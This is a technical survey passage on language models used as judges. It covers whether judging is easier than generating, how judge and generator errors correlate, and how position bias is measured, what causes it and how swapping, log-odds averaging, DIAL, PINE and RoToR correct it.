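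The models may also have recognised authentic writing without judging the content. Their imitations tended to exaggerate the period style, such as by using "thee" and "thou" where they didn't belong, and reasoning models could often point this out. In this task, though, sounding authentic is part of what makes an answer good.

Underwood and colleagues contrast their result with *The Generative AI Paradox*. They suggest that historical imitation may be unusually easy to criticise, or that reasoning models may have become better at judging relative to generating. The two results are compatible, because *The Generative AI Paradox* compared models with people.

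### Why the advantage can disappear

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a judge that has no marking guide or outside evidence and can check an answer only by solving the question again. Each question has a single correct answer. The judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability c, and compares the candidate answer with it. When the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 possible wrong answers.

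The same assumptions give a formula for pairs. The judge picks the correct candidate if it solved the question, and the wrong one if it made that particular mistake. If its answer matches neither candidate, it guesses. Its accuracy is

c + (1 − c)(k − 2) / (2(k − 1))

With c = 0.4 and a very large number of possible answers, this is 70%, the same as in the opening example. The only benefit a judge that just solves the question again gets from seeing the candidates is therefore the chance to guess between them. With five possible answers, its accuracy falls to 62.5%, because its own wrong answer is more likely to match the wrong candidate.

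Some mistakes are more common than others, and a judge often makes the same ones as the generator. If this judge's own answer matches the wrong candidate in half the cases where it fails to solve the question, its accuracy on pairs falls to 55%. If it matches in all of them, accuracy falls to 40%, which is worse than random guessing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice questions. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family as the judge, because shared mistakes were marked correct. It underrated more accurate models because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. This method relies entirely on the judge's own answers, whereas a judge that reads a candidate's working might recognise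 a correct answer that differs from its own.

Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved. After two or three rounds, checking brought almost no further gain. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance of finding a correct answer among many attempts fell. Shared mistakes may also explain this result. Song and colleagues suspect that the models rejected correct answers they rarely produced and settled on common wrong ones.

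It is harder to tell whether models are especially likely to miss errors in their own work. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's proofs than in the others, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

### Whether good solvers are good judges

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models solve questions and, separately, judge pairs of answers to them. Models that solved more questions also judged more accurately. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models reached about 95% accuracy, which suggests that most of their mistakes came from not knowing the answer.

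Yet the models also misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the pairs for questions they had solved correctly. They may have reached some of those solutions by luck. Sun and colleagues attribute the misjudgements to models solving questions less well when they are judging, as GPT-4 did when it copied a candidate's miscount in the inequality example.

To fix this, the researchers trained a judge to solve the question before comparing the candidates, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. This raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 67.0% to 72.7% on four benchmarks. The share of questions that the model solved but misjudged fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts.

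*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the same relation between answering and judging with single answers instead of pairs, using 11 judges and 21 tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the judges scored 86 to 91 out of 100 at judging answers when they had answered the question correctly themselves, and 33 to 55 when they had not.

Much of that difference may come from the measure, F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 89 if 80% of the answers are correct, but 33 if only 20% are. Questions that the judge can solve tend to be easier, so other models answer them correctly more often too. The judges did lean towards accepting answers, and on average the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share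 that were correct.

After accounting for whether the candidate answer was correct, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and judging an answer to it. The link became much stronger when they gave each judge its own answer as a reference. Providing this reference makes it easier to predict a judge's accuracy from its ability to solve questions, but it also makes the judge's own mistakes affect its judgements more.

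Models that are better at solving questions tend to be better at judging answers overall, but a model can still misjudge an answer to a question it has solved.

### When choosing is likely to help

A model benefits from an easy check only if it can carry out the check. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. Qwen 2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its own checks to filter its answers raised this by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen 2 models gained nothing, even with explicit instructions for checking. The researchers suggest that the smaller models could check mathematics because their training data included examples of it, but that the data probably had no examples of checking Sudoku.

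Checking also works better when the judge is strong and the generator is weaker. When Song and colleagues used different models for the two roles, the gain from checking grew with the judge's size and shrank with the generator's size, as larger generators made mistakes that were harder to detect. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that all three of their judges caught errors most easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. In the same tests, weaker judges failed mainly because they accepted almost every step, so a high acceptance rate is a warning sign.

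More reasoning can improve verification when the judge has steps to work through. Pandit and colleagues scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a measure that is high only if the judge both accepts correct steps and rejects wrong ones. The score rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high effort. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements did not meaningfully improve results. Extra reasoning helps much less with facts, as GPT-5.4's results showed.

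These conditions make success more likely but don't predict how accurate a particular judge will be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore recommends measuring each judge's errors on questions with known answers, separately for every model it assesses.

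## What position bias is, how it is measured and what causes it

Position bias is a judge's systematic tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. Swapping the two candidates can therefore change which one the judge picks, even though it doesn't change which is better. A single number can't describe the bias, because a judge that favours neither place overall can still often change its verdict when the candidates are swapped.

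### One hundred pairs in both orders

Suppose that a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and judges every pair in both orders.

| What the judge picks | Pairs | Correct verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer both times | 60 | 2 |
| The incorrect answer both times | 10 | 0 |
| The first candidate both times | 25 | 1 |
| The second candidate both times | 5 | 1 |

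The judge picks the same answer in both orders for 70 pairs, so its consistency is 70% and its flip rate is 30%. It is right in both orders for 60 pairs, which makes its consistent accuracy 60%. Of its 200 verdicts, 150 are correct, so its single-order accuracy is 75%. Without ties, single-order accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, because each flipped pair has one correct verdict.

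The judge picks the candidate shown first in 120 of the 200 verdicts, so the first-place share is 60%. The 120 verdicts include one for each of the 70 consistent pairs and two for each of the 25 pairs on which it picks the first candidate in both orders. Other judges can have very different combinations of these figures.

| Judge | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Single-order accuracy | First-place share |
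|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 70% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| The same, but with 15 flips towards each place | 70% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Always picks the first candidate | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, and picks whichever answer comes first on 15 pairs and whichever comes second on another 15, its first-place share is 50%, but its verdict changes with the order on 30 pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 50% if it saw each pair once in a random order, the same as tossing a coin, but it would never pick the correct answer in both orders.

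When a judge sees each pair in only one order, its score also depends on where the test puts the correct answers. The judge in the example scores 85% if the correct answer always comes first and 65% if it always comes second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, noticed this problem in CALM, a benchmark of judges' biases. The better answer always came first in its data, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers before using the data.

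### Separating order from chance

A verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. Most pairs were much more stable, but each model had eight pairs on which more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan calls the share of differing verdicts a flip rate, but it isn't the flip rate defined above. The order of the answers varied at random across the 50 judgements, so this share probably reflects both random word choice and order effects.

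To separate the effect of answer order from random variation, Lukassen and colleagues send the original prompt twice and the swapped prompt once. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change after a repetition. If 30% change after a swap and 10% after a repetition, the excess is 20 percentage points. The excess can understate the effect of order because a random change sometimes undoes a change that the swap caused.

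Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on more than 20 tasks with three measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated judgements that agree with the most common verdict, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the consistency defined above. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias on a scale from −1 (the judge always picks the answer shown first) to 1 (it always picks the answer shown second). For two candidates and no ties, it equals the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer shown second both times minus the share on which it picks the answer shown first both times. In the worked example, this is 5% − 25%, or −0.20.

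Repetition stability is easy to misread. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues ran prompts three times and allowed only two verdicts, so at least two runs had to agree, and a judge choosing at random would score 0.75 on average. In this set-up, the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree is twice the difference between the score and 1.

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when a comparison was repeated, but it changed 24% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped (stability 1.00, consistency 76%). Claude 3 Haiku changed about 22% of its verdicts after a repetition and 43% after a swap (stability 0.89, consistency 57%). Chance could account for about half of Haiku's changes after a swap, but it can't explain GPT-4o's.

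### A formula for the order effect

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning, needs only one more term to include order:

P(first candidate wins) = logistic(d + b), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is how much better the judge finds the first candidate than the second, and b is the order effect, which is positive when it favours first place and negative when it favours second. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

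Let b be 0.5. An answer that is better by 2 wins 92% of the time in first place and 82% in second. An answer that is better by only 0.2 wins 67% of the time in first place but 43% in second, so the worse answer becomes the likely winner. The order effect is the same in both cases, but it outweighs the difference in quality only when that difference is small.

If both answers are equally good, the first wins 62% of the time and the second 38%. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's preference for first place by the difference between these two figures, which is 24 points here and tanh(b/2) in general.

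The formula also shows how much the excess can understate position bias. Suppose the judge makes a fresh random draw with these probabilities every time. On the close pair, moving the better answer from first to second place lowers its chance of being picked by 24 percentage points. But a swap changes 53% of the verdicts and a repetition changes 47%, so the excess is only 6 points. The excess is a good measure for judges that rarely change their verdicts by chance, including most of those Lukassen and colleagues tested, but a poor one for judges whose verdicts are close to random.

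Researchers can estimate b with standard logistic regression software (*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, 2026). This works because the same pair can appear in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) contrasts position bias with biases that depend on a fixed property of the answer. A long answer is still long after a swap, so the verdicts alone can't show whether the judge chose it for its length or its quality.

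Leaving b out can make a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. Some models multiply d by each judge's sensitivity, a number that describes how strongly the judge responds to quality. A judge that strongly prefers one position often picks each answer once when it sees both orders. This moves its win rates towards 50%, as would happen if it could hardly tell the answers apart. When Liu and colleagues added the order effect, their estimate of Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

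The size and direction of position bias differ between judges. Using verdicts on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias and that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred whichever summary came second. Haiku clearly chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose the second.

### Flips are most common on close and hard pairs

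Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one answer was much better than the other, as the formula predicts. Prompt length made little difference. But the effect of the quality gap follows partly from how they measured that gap. They calculated it from the judges' own win rates and counted each flip as half a win for each side. A judge that flips on every pair therefore gives both sides a win rate of 50%, which makes them look equally good even if one is much better.

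*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this by using human ratings. Its six judges compared 200 school texts, which teachers had already compared for how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings and 96% in the quarter with ratings farthest apart. All six judges showed the same pattern on both sets of texts.

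Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because a flip amounts to a tie between two texts of similar quality. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on 22% of the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). This result is less reassuring when the task is to pick a correct answer. Two answers can look equally good to a judge when only one is right, so one of the two verdicts in each flip is wrong.

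Xu and colleagues measured the consistency of 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three benchmarks of chat, long answers and summaries. The judges were less consistent on harder tasks and had very poor consistency on JudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of guessing. The flip rate alone can't confirm this, because a judge that picks the first answer whenever it is unsure will also flip. The direction of the flips would help to distinguish the two, because a judge that guesses at random flips towards each position about equally often. Judges also make errors on hard pairs that swapping the order doesn't reveal. CompassJudger-7B was consistent on 69% of the JudgeBench pairs but right in both orders on only 49%, so it picked the wrong answer twice on the other 20%.

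In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They asked the questions first with a passage that contained the answer, then without the passage, and finally with both answers replaced by irrelevant ones, so that each version was harder than the last. The models also chose between two replies from a Reddit debating forum, one of which had changed the original poster's mind. The table shows how often three of the five models picked the correct or more persuasive answer when it came first and when it came second.

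| Setting | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 92% / 91% | 93% / 91% | 94% / 85% |
| Without the passage | 70% / 66% | 77% / 61% | 66% / 29% |
| Two irrelevant answers* | 41% / 59% | 62% / 26% | 65% / 11% |
| Replies from the forum | 30% / 82% | 32% / 81% | 41% / 76% |

*Neither answer is correct, so the figures are for one of the two, chosen in advance.

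Labruna and colleagues say the bias grows exponentially, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that. Llama and Gemini also often replied in the wrong format on the harder versions, which makes their figures less reliable than Gemma's. Even so, order had little effect on Gemma's and Gemini's choices when the passage settled the question, and a large effect on every model's choices when nothing settled it. A constant b would make the effect of order grow in this way, but it can't explain why Gemini was biased towards the first answer on the questions and the second on the forum replies.

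This kind of reversal is common. Among pairs it judged inconsistently, GPT-5.4-mini favoured the answer shown first on 97% of school texts but only 3% of essays. An estimate of b therefore holds only for the judge and kind of task it was measured on.

### Why the order can matter at all

In each layer of a transformer, tokens take in information from other tokens through attention. In most language models attention is causal, which means each token can use only the text before it. In a pairwise prompt, the model therefore processes the first candidate without any information about the second, but it can interpret the second using the first. It can use both candidates in full only when processing the text after them, including the verdict. Swapping the candidates changes which one the model processes with knowledge of the other.

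Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, identify causal attention and position encoding as the two parts of a transformer that depend on order. Position encoding gives the model information about where each token is. All the other operations treat a token the same way wherever it appears. Without these two parts, the order of the candidates could not affect the verdict, but their presence alone doesn't determine which position a judge will favour.

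*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that causal attention on its own tends to favour early text. Suppose a prompt has four blocks: the instructions, the first candidate, the second candidate and the verdict. Each block attends equally to itself and to every block before it. After one layer, each block contributes 25% to the verdict. In the second layer, the verdict draws on blocks that already contain information from earlier ones, so the instructions now contribute 52%, the first candidate 27%, the second candidate 15% and the verdict's own block 6%. The first candidate contributes more than the second because it also reaches the verdict through the second.

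*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar pull towards the start from the structure of the network alone, so it should exist before any training. But the mathematics doesn't apply directly to a judge. Wu and colleagues show that, with enough layers, all the influence would end up with the first token, but that token usually belongs to the instructions and is the same in both orders. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds that this doesn't happen in large modern models, and that some favour early text and others late text.

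Position encoding can have the opposite effect. The most widely used method, rotary position encoding, rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on each token's position. How well two tokens match then depends on the distance between them, and the match tends to weaken as they get further apart. This favours the second candidate, which is closer to the verdict. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by having Llama 3 8B answer questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They found that causal attention generally favoured distant documents and rotary encoding favoured nearby ones. They did not measure this balance for a judge with two candidates, where it could be different.

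### Habits from training

Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini's preference reverses between school texts and essays while its architecture stays the same. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that later arguments often rebut or improve on earlier ones. This would fit the results for forum replies, where all five models favoured whichever reply came second, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training text.

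Lukassen and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight showed position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which showed no such bias when it judged the same pairs itself. (The researchers count an effect as a bias only if they can be confident that it exceeds 5 points.)

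Turning Qwen into a decision model therefore seems to have increased the order effect. The extra training may be the cause, but the decision models also received their requests in a different form and gave no explanation before the verdict, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes. Training can reduce the effect, however. Xu and colleagues trained a judge to be much more consistent without changing its architecture.

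### First place and the letter A

Most pairwise prompts label the first candidate A and the second B. Swapping the candidates therefore can't separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward the first position, because whichever candidate comes first is labelled A.

To separate the two preferences, researchers can vary the labels and the order independently. For two candidates this takes four prompts, because each order is shown once with label A first and once with label B first. If c in the formula is the preference for the letter A, ordinary prompts measure b + c and prompts with reversed labels measure b − c. For example, if a judge favours first place by 0.5 and the letter B by 0.5, then c is −0.5, and the two preferences cancel out in ordinary prompts but add up to 1 when the labels are reversed.

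Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with more than two options. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that shuffling the letters, so that B could label an option in any position, barely reduced the models' bias, but removing the letters and having the models choose by content reduced it notably. The researchers concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause. For two Llama 2 models, though, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests, which could happen if preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out.

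*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test, but the results were inconclusive because the bias changed by very different amounts in different models. Replacing the letters with rare symbols did not remove the bias. In *SCOPE* (2025), hiding the labels and shuffling the options each removed only part of the bias.

Some models that process images as well as text show the two preferences more clearly. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured A whether the labels ran from A to D or from D to A, so it preferred the letter itself. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model showed a preference for place. It chose the best image from small sets labelled with two-character codes, unrelated to the order, instead of letters. It picked the first image 52% of the time, although an even spread of choices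 would have given 28%.

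## Cancelling the effect of order without retraining the judge

Users can counter position bias without retraining the judge by changing how the prompts present the candidates, how a program combines the verdicts, or how the model processes the prompt. We can compare these methods using the judge from the earlier worked example. Out of 100 pairs, it picked the correct answer in both orders on 60, picked the incorrect answer in both orders on 10, and changed its verdict with the order on the other 30.

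### One prompt per pair, in random order

Choosing at random which candidate comes first takes the least compute, because it needs no extra prompts. It also stops a judge's score from depending on where a test puts the correct answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen1.5-4B, on RewardBench. It picked the correct answer 29.5% of the time when that answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. With the order shuffled, the model scored 53.1%, almost exactly halfway between the two.

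Shuffling leaves the judge as biased as before. The bias averages out over many pairs, but order can still decide any single verdict. In the worked example, the random order would decide 30 of the 100 verdicts. The score would be 75% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation due to random order would be less than 0.3 points. Random order can therefore be good enough for comparing two models over thousands of questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants the better of two answers to a single question.

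### Two prompts per pair, accepting only agreement

The most common remedy is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and accept its verdict only if it picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of prompts. In the example, this method produces 70 decisions, of which 60 (86%) are right.

That is 11 points above 75%, but it excludes the 30 pairs on which the judge's two verdicts disagree. If a system has to return an answer for every pair and picks at random for those 30, its accuracy is again 75%, with twice as many calls to the judge. Swapping improves the selection only if the system then decides those 30 pairs better than chance. For example, a second judge that is right on 80% of them would raise the total accuracy to 84%.

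The score also depends on how the researchers count flips, which are pairs where the judge changes its choice when the order of the answers is swapped. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and flips on 30%. It scores 75% if a flip counts as a tie worth half a point, 60% (its consistent accuracy) if a flip counts as a failure, and 86% if the researchers drop flipped pairs. Dropping them is the easiest method to abuse, because a judge that gets 10 easy pairs right and flips on the other 90 would score 100%.

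Wang, Yuan and colleagues drop the flipped pairs from their ranking in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) but report how many there were. They had four models read 200 groups of related papers and propose an experiment for each group, including the result that would refute the hypothesis. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the proposals in pairs, giving 2,400 verdicts on 1,200 pairs. They "fold" each pair of verdicts into one outcome, so that the two don't count as independent observations. A pair is order-stable if the same proposal wins both times, and order-sensitive if the winner changes or either verdict is a tie. There were 950 stable pairs and 250 sensitive ones.

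The ranking stayed the same when the researchers counted the 250 order-sensitive pairs as ties, but the margins depend on how those pairs are counted. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both orders on 90 pairs, lost in both orders on 38, and had order-sensitive results on 72. Its win rate is 70% if the order-sensitive pairs are excluded and 63% if they count as ties. If all 72 had gone to Claude, Claude would have won by 110 to 90. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 won 180 of 200 pairs in both orders, so it would win however the order-sensitive pairs were counted. Readers can make these calculations only because the researchers published the number of order-sensitive pairs.

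### How much swapping helped in practice

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues), compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The swapping method kept a verdict if it was the same in both orders and otherwise declared a tie. The tests used 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had labelled A, B or tie, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

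The main measure on MT-Bench was the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human label. Soumik also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for chance agreement:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human label on 63.5% of pairs when it judged each pair in only one order. Chance alone would give about 37.5% agreement, so kappa is 26/62.5, or 0.416. The table shows each measure with one order and after swapping.

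| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Share of ties, MT-Bench | Agreement, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 → 0.502 | 4% → 13% | 80.0% → 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 → 0.503 | 4% → 17% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 → 0.485 | 4% → 21% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 → 0.480 | 3% → 14% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 → 0.380 | 24% → 33% | 74.0% → 70.0% |

Swapping raised kappa for every judge on MT-Bench but lowered agreement for every judge on LLMBar, mostly because of ties. The rule can only keep a verdict or replace it with a tie, so it can improve agreement only on pairs that people also called a tie. On MT-Bench, those made up 24% of the pairs, and four of the judges had declared ties on far fewer. Claude had already declared ties on 24%, which probably explains why it gained so little. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counts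 as an error.

Soumik advises against swapping on pairs like those in LLMBar. This advice is right if a tie is as bad as a wrong answer, but too strong if a person can look at the tied pairs. The fall in agreement doesn't mean the judges became worse at telling the answers apart.

Kappa also rose when the prompt required the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, in both orders. It reached 0.549 for Flash and 0.522 for Claude. Claude's ties fell to 12%, because its two verdicts disagreed less often. These tests took place between April and June 2025, so the size of the gains may be different for current judges.

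### Averaging the judge's probabilities

A verdict of A or B doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, but the judge favours this answer much more strongly in the first order than it favours the other answer in the second. Averaging the two probabilities takes this difference into account and gives this answer a 67.5% chance of being better, so it wins.

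The best scale for averaging is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the formula from the previous section, d is how much better the judge finds the answer and b is the advantage of coming first. The answer's log-odds are then

- d + b when it comes first,
- d − b when it comes second,
- d on average.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the order effect exactly. In the example, the log-odds are 2.94 and −0.41, which average 1.27, or a probability of 78%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives only 67.5%. *DIAL* proves that whenever there is an order effect and one answer is better, the averaged probability is too close to 50% but on the correct side. Both averages therefore give the same winner.

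The difference matters when researchers use the probabilities to rank many candidates. Suppose b is 2, X is better than Y by 2, and Y is better than Z by 2, so X should be better than Z by 4. The averaged probabilities, converted back to log-odds, give gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 2.74. The two small gaps don't add up to the large one, so no single set of strengths fits all three.

Averaging needs two prompts and a judge that provides probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from repeated verdicts works poorly for clear-cut pairs, because ten wins out of ten give infinite log-odds. The cancellation also assumes that both answers gain equally from coming first. If a long answer gains more than a short one, half the difference remains in the average.

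Balancing the two orders goes back to *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), which showed early on that swapping two answers can change a judge's verdict. Its remedy, balanced position calibration, has the judge score the answers in both orders and averages each answer's scores. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, each answer receives the bonus once, so it cancels.

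Judging each pair in both orders sometimes makes little difference to the final result. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) selects an answer from many solutions to competition mathematics problems by combining pairwise comparisons with separate scores for each solution. The judge outputs the probability that the first solution is better, and the method uses the difference between the two orders, so a fixed bonus for first place cancels here too. Using both orders selected the correct answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% or 97.6% for a single order, depending on which one was used.

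The individual comparisons may still have been affected by position bias. Each selection draws on many comparisons and relies heavily on the separate scores, which involve no order. Without those scores, accuracy in the same setting fell to 84.7%. Many of the problems were also easy enough that nearly every method got them right.

### Estimating the order effect from many pairs

*DIAL* removes the order effect from a ranking without needing verdicts on both orders of every pair. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the verdicts at once, with a separate order term b for each judge and d as the difference between the two candidates' strengths. It then ranks the candidates by their fitted strengths, leaving out b.

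Three comparisons show how this can work. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The log-odds that the first candidate wins are

(X − Y + b), (Y − Z + b) and (Z − X + b).

The strengths cancel when these are added, leaving 3b, so the order effect can be calculated even though no pair appears in both orders.

Some designs make this impossible. If an evaluation always shows new models first and compares them only with older models, a first-place advantage of b has the same effect on the verdicts as raising every new model's strength by b. We then can't tell from the data whether the new models are better or the judge favours first place. *DIAL* gives a general test for this, based on closed loops of comparisons like the one above. If comparisons link all the candidates, showing just one pair in both orders is enough to identify b, although a precise estimate takes more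 data.

The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks of human preferences, using five judges sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons had the order swapped, a ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made it worse still. The versions of DIAL with an order term remained stable.

This method can work with only one prompt per pair, but it corrects the ranking, not the individual verdicts. It also assumes that b is the same for every pair a judge compares, although the order effect can reverse between tasks. The order term has less to correct if every pair already appears equally often in both orders.

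### Changing the computation inside the model

The methods so far leave the judge's computation alone. PINE, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed, changes it so that the order of the candidates can't affect the output. It works on the two parts of a transformer that depend on order, causal attention and position encoding:

1. Each candidate can draw on the other, not only the second on the first. Within each candidate, tokens still see only earlier tokens, because otherwise the model would lose the order of the words.
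2. While the model processes a candidate, it treats that candidate as the last one in the prompt, whatever its real place.
3. For the text after the candidates, including the verdict, the model calculates how strongly each token attends to each candidate when position information is left out. It divides by the candidate's length, since a plain sum favoured long answers. The candidate with more attention then gets the nearer position.
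4. The model repeats this for every token in every layer.

These steps don't use the original order, so swapping the blocks of text doesn't change the output. The proof covers only the order of the blocks. If a swap also moves the label A from one answer to the other, the blocks have changed, and the judge could still favour whichever answer is labelled A.

The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench for six of the nine models tested. The midpoint is the average of the two fixed orders.

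| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

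Wang, Zhang and colleagues report gains for PINE over shuffled order that average about 7 points across the nine models. Shuffling should give a score near the midpoint between the scores for the two fixed orders, yet for four of the models it scored lower than either. Measured from the midpoint, PINE's average gain is about 3.6 points, and Qwen1.5 72B loses almost 7. On the whole of RewardBench, the average gain from the midpoint is less than one point.

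A fairer comparison is with a method that runs the judge on both orders and averages the results. On the reasoning pairs, this method scored 69.0% with Llama 3 8B and 58.2% with Qwen1.5 7B, while PINE scored 73.4% and 63.0%. On the full benchmark, PINE was ahead by less than one point. These results are some evidence that letting the judge use each candidate when processing the other helps with reasoning, but they come from only two small models.

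PINE took about twice as long as normal judging, roughly the same as running the judge in both orders, although the researchers had not optimised their code. It also requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with a judge available only through a company's interface.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, found a practical flaw in PINE. The attention scores it sorts by can be so close that the computer rounds them to the same value, and the original order may then break the tie. With 30 documents in the prompt, only 17.3 of the scores were distinct on average. *RoToR* does not report how often ties occur with two candidates.

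Their own method, RoToR, sorts the blocks once by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and uses this order throughout. Each block must appear last while the model processes it, so RoToR rotates the order to put that block at the end. If the sorted order is P, Q, R, the model uses Q, R, P for block P, then R, P, Q for block Q, and P, Q, R for block R. For the text after the blocks, it always uses P, Q, R. Two blocks tie in the sort only if they are identical.

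RoToR did better than PINE at answering questions from sets of documents. With 30 documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 59% with RoToR and 54% with PINE, and RoToR took 43% less time. Yoon and colleagues did not report results for pairwise judging. On multiple-choice questions, RoToR lowered the same model's average accuracy across reorderings of the options from 65.5% to 62.8%. Some options, such as "none of the above", make sense only in a particular place. Using whichever was more confident, the normal model or RoToR, restored the accuracy but brought back some dependence on order.

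Sorting also shows why perfect consistency is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. A program could put two candidates in alphabetical order and then use an ordinary prompt. Swapping the candidates would never change the verdict, but a judge that favours second place would favour whichever answer comes later in the alphabet. RoToR also lets the model use each candidate when processing the other, but it still puts the alphabetically later answer nearest the verdict.

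### Errors that survive a swap

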